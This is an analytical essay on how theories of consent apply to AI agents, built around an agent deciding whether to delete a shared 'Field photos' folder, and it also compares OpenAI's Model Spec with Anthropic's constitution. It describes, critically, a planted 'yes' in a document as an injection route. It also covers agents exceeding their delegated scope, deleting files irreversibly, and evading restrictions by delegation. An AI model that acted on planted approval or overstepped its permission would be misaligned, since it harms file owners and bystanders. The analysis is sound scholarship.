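The model has no rule by which one consent implies another or passes to someone else. Apeiron and colleagues note that earlier work often lacks such rules, and their second requirement sets a strict default. Consent to scanning is not consent to storing, and one agent can't rely on consent given to another.

This default becomes awkward when agents work together. In *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), a paper on her doctoral research, Apeiron imagines a user who lets an agent send meeting invitations and pass this permission to other agents. One of those agents then invites someone the user doesn't want there. Apeiron asks whether the user has given up the right to decide who comes, and leaves the question open.

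*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers robots as well as software, proposes recording the answer in the consent itself. The record lists the person, the permitted kinds of action, the places, the period and any exclusions. It also includes a value P, which is 0 by default and 1 if the agent may pass the permission on. Software can check the record each time one agent hands work to another. Setting P to 1 is like Raz's car owner letting a sister decide who may borrow the car. But the record would not settle Apeiron's case unless the user had thought to list the unwanted guest among the exclusions.

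*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) treats delegation as consent to a procedure, within a stated scope, instead of consent to each decision. On this view, nobody should presume that consent in one area carries over to another, or that a person still agrees to a delegation because it is still in place. Under Apeiron and colleagues' fourth requirement, by contrast, consent stays in force until someone acts to end it or its conditions run out. The two proposals therefore differ over a user who set an "allow" rule a year ago, with no end date, and has since forgotten it.

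## What each theory implies an AI should treat as binding

Whether a forgotten "allow" rule still counts depends on why the user's original click counted. Raz, Owens, Healey, Hurd and Manson explain why a "yes" counts between people. They were not writing about AI agents, so applying their theories to agents takes some inference, and these philosophers might reject some of the results.

### Whose duty ends?

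Consent ends a duty, so consenting to an agent's action changes nothing for the agent unless it has duties. An agent has no legal duties. In *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, Rida (2025) explains that European law treats an agent as a technical means of expressing a person's will. The agent bears no liability, so anyone with a complaint has to bring it against people or companies. Morality may differ from the law here, but even someone who thinks an agent can wrong people will probably want to hold its makers to account as well.

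If the agent has no duties, consent releases the people responsible for it. Suppose your neighbour's robot mower has an app that lets you mark your lawn as open to it. Marking your lawn releases your neighbour from the duty to keep the mower off it. Similarly, a folder's owner who tells an agent it may delete the folder releases whoever would have to answer for the deletion.

Those people can be hard to list. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that one agent may combine a base model, plugins, a memory of the user and further agents, all from different contributors. The formal model of Apeiron and colleagues names a receiver for each consent, which is awkward if five firms contributed to the deletion. The natural reading is that the owner releases all five from only the duty not to delete this folder. So a plugin maker who copies the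 photographs before they are deleted still wrongs the owner.

When an agent deletes exactly what its owner told it to delete, one could object that the owner is just using a tool, which doesn't involve consent. An owner who drags a folder to the bin doesn't give the mouse permission. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) compare a user's agent to a browser that the user has chosen. The comparison suits this kind of agent, but it is less apt when the agent picked the folder itself. The owner then has to say yes or no to something a company's product is about to do, and without a "yes" the company would be answerable for destroying the owner's files.

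An agent should therefore treat a signal as binding when it releases the people behind the agent from a duty. Even a well-designed agent will sometimes get this wrong, just as Bolinger's doctor is misled by a forged consent form.

### Can software recognise an intention?

On Enoch's account, a request requires an addressee who recognises what the speaker intends, and on Manson's, consent requires a speaker who aims for that recognition. If software recognises nothing, an owner who types "yes" to an agent's proposed deletion seems only to trigger it, much as a higher price triggers a reason to buy less milk.

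One reply is that an agent recognises enough for the owner's permission to take effect. It responds differently to "yes, delete it" and "yes, I've seen that folder", and it can ask which folder the owner means. Philosophers will disagree about whether this amounts to grasping an intention, but the permission should not depend on their settling the question.

It is safer to treat the company as the addressee of a user's consent. A charity that puts out a clothes bin has decided in advance how to interpret people putting clothes in it. Donors release the charity from its duty not to take their clothes, even though nobody watches the bin. Likewise, a company that builds an agent to act on users' approvals has decided in advance how to interpret a "yes". Manson can accept this because he thinks an unread note gives permission if its writer meant for someone to recognize it. Even a user who is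 sure that software understands nothing can intend the company to go by the record.

Less of Healey's theory applies here, because an owner can't reach a shared understanding with a program that has no attitude to them. Software that blocks the agent after a click on "deny" does give the owner control. His theory still allows the "yes" to give permission, but the reason for the permission has to come from the owner's interest in control, as with the surgeon who asks only to stay out of prison.

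### Permitting and instructing

A message to an agent often gives both permission and an instruction, as "Delete the folder" does. "You may delete it if you run out of space" only gives permission, which is not in itself a reason to act, so an agent with plenty of space has no reason to delete the folder. "Free up ten gigabytes" is an instruction that leaves open which deletions the owner permits.

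A task and the permission to do it can also end separately. An owner who writes "don't bother deleting it" has cancelled the task but may not mind if the folder is deleted later, while one who writes "leave it alone" has withdrawn permission to delete it.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI describes this as a misunderstanding of the task. It is also a failure of consent, because the user gave an instruction but never agreed to lose the files.

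Owens's definition, read strictly, implies that an instruction permits only what the user meant to permit. That seems too narrow. Someone who asks a guest to make coffee has surely permitted the guest to open the cupboard, whether or not they thought about cupboards. An instruction plausibly permits the steps anyone would expect the task to involve. Deleting duplicates might be one of them, but deleting every file is not. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar balance, in which a model fills in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. A consent theory adds that gaps in an instruction are also gaps in the permission, and the agent can't close them by deciding that a further step would be useful.

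### Five signals for one deletion

An agent is clearing an owner's storage and finds a folder called "Field photos", which several colleagues can open. Suppose for now that everything in it belongs to the owner. Nobody can restore the folder once it has gone, so the agent is set up to delete it only with the owner's approval. One of the following then happens:

- Typed yes: the agent asks whether it may delete the folder, and the owner types "Yes, delete Field photos."
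- Copied words: the agent opens a document and finds the sentence "Yes, delete Field photos" in it.
- Relayed approval: another agent reports that the owner has agreed.
- Unread click: a box appears, and the owner clicks "always allow" without reading it.
- Prediction: a model estimates that the owner would agree if asked.

| Does the owner's permission exist? | Typed yes | Copied words | Relayed approval | Unread click | Prediction |
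|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | Yes | No | If the owner agreed, or gave the other agent the decision | His tests conflict | No |
| Owens | Yes | No | If the owner agreed | No, unless the owner meant to permit such things | No |
| Healey | Yes | No | If the owner agreed | Probably | No |
| Hurd | Yes, if the owner intends the deletion | No | If the owner agreed and intends the deletion | No | No |
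| Manson | Yes | No | If the owner agreed | No, unless the owner meant to permit such things | No |
| Social rules | Yes | No | Depends on the rule about who may speak for the owner | Depends on the rule | No |

The theories agree that the typed "yes" permits the deletion, but for different reasons. Raz would say that it is good for people to be able to let others clear out their files, and that there is little reason to type "yes" in answer to this question except to give that permission. For Owens, the deletion would have been a wrong only without such a declaration. On an authority-based theory, it is enough that the person in charge of the folder has decided. For Manson, the company has a duty not to delete the folder without consent, and the owner has met that condition by consenting. A conventionalist can point to the familiar practice of answering such questions.

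#### The sentence in the document

The copied words match the typed ones, but the owner has not addressed them to the agent. An attacker may have planted them, or they may come from the minutes of a meeting about another folder of the same name. In the terms used for human acts, the sentence is a token of the same type of wording but not a token of consenting. On Hurd's theory, an owner who has privately resolved to let the folder go has already given permission, but that permission comes from the resolve, not from the document.

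The verdict would change if the owner had written the sentence for agents to find. If the folder contained a note from the owner saying that any agent may delete the folder after June, Raz, Owens and Manson would all count it as consent, since the owner means to permit the deletion and expects readers to understand that. So it matters who wrote the words and for whom, not whether they appear in a chat window or a file.

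Yet an agent often can't tell a genuine note from a forged one. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, a model should ignore instructions in quoted text, images and tool results unless someone with real authority tells it to follow them. An agent following this rule will sometimes disregard permission the owner really gave, and the owner will have to repeat one sentence. But an agent that trusted every such note could destroy the folder on a stranger's word. Bolinger's reasoning about who should bear the risk of error supports the rule, even though the theories of consent don't imply that the note is worthless.

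#### The prediction

A model's prediction that the owner would agree, however accurate, is not consent, because the owner has done nothing. Enoch's example is a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but has not said yes. Memories of earlier conversations are not consent to a new action either. If the owner approved three similar deletions last month, that is evidence about what they want and perhaps a good reason to ask them.

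OpenAI's current Model Spec has the same implication. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes a passage on what a model should do when it thinks a user might later regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. The model may raise the point and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually think as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's stated worry is that a model that privately decides what someone really wants would substitute its own judgement for theirs. This is close to Enoch's concern for sovereignty.

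Only the well-being version of the autonomy view would treat the prediction differently, because a sufficiently accurate model could show what would benefit the owner without anyone asking them. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a further reason to reject that version.

An owner can also give permission in advance that lets a model rely on its predictions of what the owner would agree to. The permission comes from that earlier act, and its wording determines what it covers. "Delete whatever I would agree to delete" gives permission only where the prediction is correct, so the company bears the risk of a mistake. If the owner instead says "Delete whatever you think I would agree to delete," the model has permission even where its prediction is wrong, as long as it really made that prediction.

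#### The unread click

The owner who clicks "always allow" has at least done something, and the theories disagree about this case. Owens and Manson define consent by what a person means to permit. An owner who clicks only to get rid of the box means to permit nothing, so on their views the deletion wrongs the owner. Hurd reaches the same verdict because the owner never intended the folder to be deleted. But other owners know that the box is a request for permission, don't care what for, and want the agent to get on with its work. They have decided to leave things to the agent, and an authority-based theory has no reason to ignore that decision, though the decision may not cover something as drastic as deleting years of photographs.

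Healey would probably count the click as consent, because the company can see the click but not that the person clicking was distracted. Bolinger might count it for minor acts, but she would expect the agent to ask about this folder by name before a deletion that can't be undone.

Raz's theory gives conflicting answers. An owner who knows that the button grants some permission comes close to meeting his definition of consent, like the visitor who walks into the park. But his test for legal powers depends on why people generally perform acts of that type. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) recalls building a system at a consumer technology company that required users to accept new terms of service, and reports that they spent a median of under four seconds on the screen. If people mostly click "allow" to make a box disappear, the click fails Raz's test, which a signature usually passes.

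Designers could change this verdict without changing the owner's rights. For example, an agent might ask the owner to type the folder's name before it deletes anything. Hardly anyone would type "Field photos" into a box except to have that folder deleted, so typing it would be a much better candidate for the exercise of a normative power.

If the power to consent rests on social rules, what an AI should treat as binding depends on which rule people accept. A rule based on apparent intention would count an unread click on "always allow" as consent. European data protection law is stricter about the use of personal data. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* that it requires a clear affirmative act showing agreement that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and separate consent for each purpose. The unread click is an affirmative act, but it is hardly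 specific or informed.

The theories disagree about the click because they disagree about what the power to consent is for. If it exists so that people can decide what happens to what is theirs, the thoughtless click uses the power badly or not at all, because the owner decided nothing about the folder. If it exists partly so that others can know what they are permitted to do, the click does most of what consent should do.

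The forgotten rule is an easier case. A user who read the options a year ago and deliberately chose "allow" met Owens's, Manson's and Healey's conditions for consent at the time, and forgetting a permission doesn't withdraw it, just as falling asleep doesn't end a loan of the car. Hurd may have to disagree if she takes consent to be an intention that must last until the act. Raz could add that people are better off if old permissions lapse after a while, but this again raises Murphy's question of whether that benefit would make them lapse.

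### Approval at second hand

Suppose that the agent clearing the storage hears about the owner's approval from a second agent, which handles the owner's email. The report might rest on any of these facts:

1. The owner asked the email agent to pass on a "yes".
2. The owner told the email agent to decide which folders should go, and it chose this one.
3. The owner told the email agent that it could delete the folder itself.
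4. The owner said nothing of the kind, and the email agent misread a message or an attacker took control of it.

An email agent that only passes on a "yes" is a messenger, and the owner has consented just as they would by letter. If the owner let the email agent choose the folders, the permission seems to come from a chained power, like the one the car owner gave her sister. If the owner allowed only the email agent to delete the folder, the storage agent has permission only if the owner didn't mind which program deleted it. Apeiron and colleagues would assume that the owner did mind, since their model requires a new consent for each new recipient. An invented report of consent gives no permission under any of the theories, except where a social rule makes the owner answerable for appearances.

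The storage agent may receive the same sentence in all of these cases, so it should treat the sentence as evidence about what the owner did and look for better evidence before doing anything irreversible.

The earlier question about intention also applies to a chained power. The sister who lends the car makes her own decision and intends to release the borrower. If an agent can't intend to release anyone, it can't use a power of its own, so it can't be the second link in the chain. Pattison and colleagues' account avoids this problem. They hold that a person who acts through an authorised delegate exercises an entitlement the person already has, and that the delegate needs no new one. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, and argue that blocking a surrogate blocks the patient's own exercise of authority.

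Suppose the owner told the email agent to choose folders nobody needed and delete them, and it chose the field photographs, which the owner treasures. The two descriptions may then give different results. On Raz's model, the choice is valid if the folder was among those the owner left to the agent, because a poor use of a power is still a use of it. Pattison and colleagues require an agent to act within the scope the user authorised and for purposes the user defined. The deletion serves no purpose of the owner's, so the agent has arguably overstepped. Their description protects the owner better, but it leaves anyone who deals with the agent less sure whether its choices are valid.

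The comparison with surrogates is also limited because a surrogate decides when the patient can't, whereas the owner of the folder can usually answer a message. Pattison and colleagues use the comparison to argue that websites should let users' agents in, and it suits that purpose. But it gives no reason to believe an agent every time the agent reports that its user has approved something.

Their main case also involves a second power-holder. A shopping website may have let a customer in without agreeing to let in the customer's agent, much as a host who invites a guest hasn't invited the guest's film crew. Amazon made this kind of complaint when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. According to Rida, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's agent had improperly accessed customers' accounts and disguised itself as a human visitor, which Perplexity disputes. Pattison and colleagues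 report that the court seems to be moving towards requiring authorisation from both the user and the platform. They would rather presume that an agent may do whatever its user may do. They argue that a platform can forbid customers to share an account with friends because the friends would get something they ought to pay for, whereas an agent gains nothing for itself. An authority-based theory gives less support to this presumption, since it holds that people with authority over who may enter don't have to show that the entry would harm them. Pattison and colleagues could answer that a company with great power over people's lives lacks the sort of authority over its website that a host has over a home.

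European law on agents that overstep their authority draws on both intention and appearance. Rida explains that an agent's act binds the user only within the authority the user gave it, except where someone reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority. The European Union is also introducing digital wallets that can hold a statement of an agent's authority, such as permission to spend up to €100 on someone's behalf, which a merchant can check online. Such a statement would help the storage agent tell a genuine approval from an invented one, but it wouldn't help much with the treasured photographs, because the owner did authorise the email agent to choose.

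Kadaboina proposes a different kind of record for agents that accept another service's terms on someone's behalf. The agent would record whether it understood and accepted each clause and, before each act, which clause it had considered and why it was going ahead. Kadaboina calls this proof of adherence, as opposed to proof that somebody once clicked "accept". An auditor could use the record to see how the agent reached a conclusion. But if the agent had misunderstood its user, the record would contain the same misunderstanding, and the agent's reasons for believing it had permission would not give it permission.

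### People who were never asked

A shared folder usually contains more than one person's files. Suppose a colleague, Priya, keeps the only copy of her interview recordings in "Field photos", and the agent deletes everything in it after the folder's owner types "yes". The owner has released the company from a duty it owed the owner. Priya has released neither the company nor the owner, so she can complain about both.

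On all the theories, the folder's owner cannot consent for Priya. The authority-based theories give the most direct explanation, which is that the recordings belong to her. Raz would say that it isn't desirable for one person to be able to give away another's protection. For Owens, the permissive interest is Priya's, and she has declared nothing. A social rule could change the result. If the office had a well-known rule that whoever sets up a folder may empty it after a week's notice, the owner would be free to delete Priya's recordings once the week was over. This would be because of the terms on which she used the folder, not because the owner can consent for her.

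The people in the photographs are bystanders too. They probably have no complaint if the pictures disappear, but they may well have one if the agent moves the pictures to a public album to save space. The owner's approval would not remove that complaint, just as Alice's consent does not cover the friends who appear beside her in Singh's example.

Their own earlier consent may not remove it either. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks, and the resulting model could also produce political endorsements in the actor's voice. They argue that people can't meaningfully agree to uses that nobody could foresee at the time. Villagers who posed for a research report have not agreed to whatever a later system could make of their faces. People often consent to broad and uncertain things, as patients do in experiments, but those patients at least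 know what the doctors will do to them, even if they don't know how it will turn out.

Pistilli and Trevelin add that withdrawing consent achieves little after a company has trained a model on someone's data, because removing that data's influence is very difficult. Deleting a folder is a simpler example of the same problem. The owner or Priya can refuse at any time before the deletion, but refusing afterwards has no effect.

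An agent needs a bystander's consent only where its makers or its user would otherwise wrong that person, so it doesn't have to track down everyone its work affects. People may delete their own holiday pictures without asking the strangers in the background, because they owe those strangers no duty to keep the pictures. Pattison and colleagues, who argue for wide access for users' agents, accept the privacy of third parties as a good reason to restrict those agents. This fits their starting point that an agent merely exercises its user's entitlement, since the agent then can't be entitled to more than the user is.

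### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

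OpenAI calls this ranking of instructions the chain of command, and Mowshowitz notes that it is essentially the same as in 2025. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's fixed rules came first, followed by its adjustable rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context could override. Quoted text, tool results and the assistant's own messages had no authority unless an instruction gave them some, as when a user told the model to follow the steps in a file. This arrangement is very close to a chained power. Under it, a report from another agent that arrives as a tool result doesn't count as the user's approval unless someone higher up has said it should.

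Two changes in the 2026 version are relevant to approval. Mowshowitz reports a new note that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act or causing it indirectly. An agent that may not delete the folder therefore may not ask the email agent to delete it. This follows from the theories of consent too, since nobody can pass on a permission they don't have. OpenAI also added guidance on using memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes this as the most interesting part for teams that build agents on OpenAI's models.

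Anthropic sets out its aims for Claude in what it calls a constitution. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss it as a 20,000-word document that Anthropic uses in training and that relies more on virtue and practical judgement than on rigid rules. The constitution also ranks the people Claude deals with. The chapter *Understanding Principals* distinguishes Anthropic, operators and users, who warrant different kinds of trust, with Anthropic at the top. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. For the folder, this suggests that OpenAI would rather decide a copied sentence's standing by a rule about where it came from, while Anthropic would rely more on Claude's judgement of what the owner would think of acting on it.

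Neither company promises that its models always behave as described. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* contains a similar warning about Claude.

Both rankings cover whose instructions the model should follow, not whose consent an act requires. In OpenAI's chain of command, a developer's instruction outranks a user's. Suppose a developer has told an agent to delete large folders every Friday, and the owner of the "Field photos" folder tells it not to. Under the ranking alone, the agent should follow the developer. Under the theories of consent, it should leave the folder alone unless the owner agreed to the weekly deletion when signing up, because control over the agent does not give the developer power over someone else's photographs.

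The same gap appears below the user. Priya gives the agent no instructions, so she has no place in either ranking, but the agent needs her consent before it deletes her recordings. OpenAI covers some such cases in other ways. Newsroom America reports that models should consider the circumstances of everyone their actions affect. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's fixed rules now put more emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law. But the 2026 version also now lets users explicitly override the principle that a model should control its side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this change but allows that it may make little practical difference. On any of the theories of consent, the owner can waive that protection for their own files but not for Priya's.
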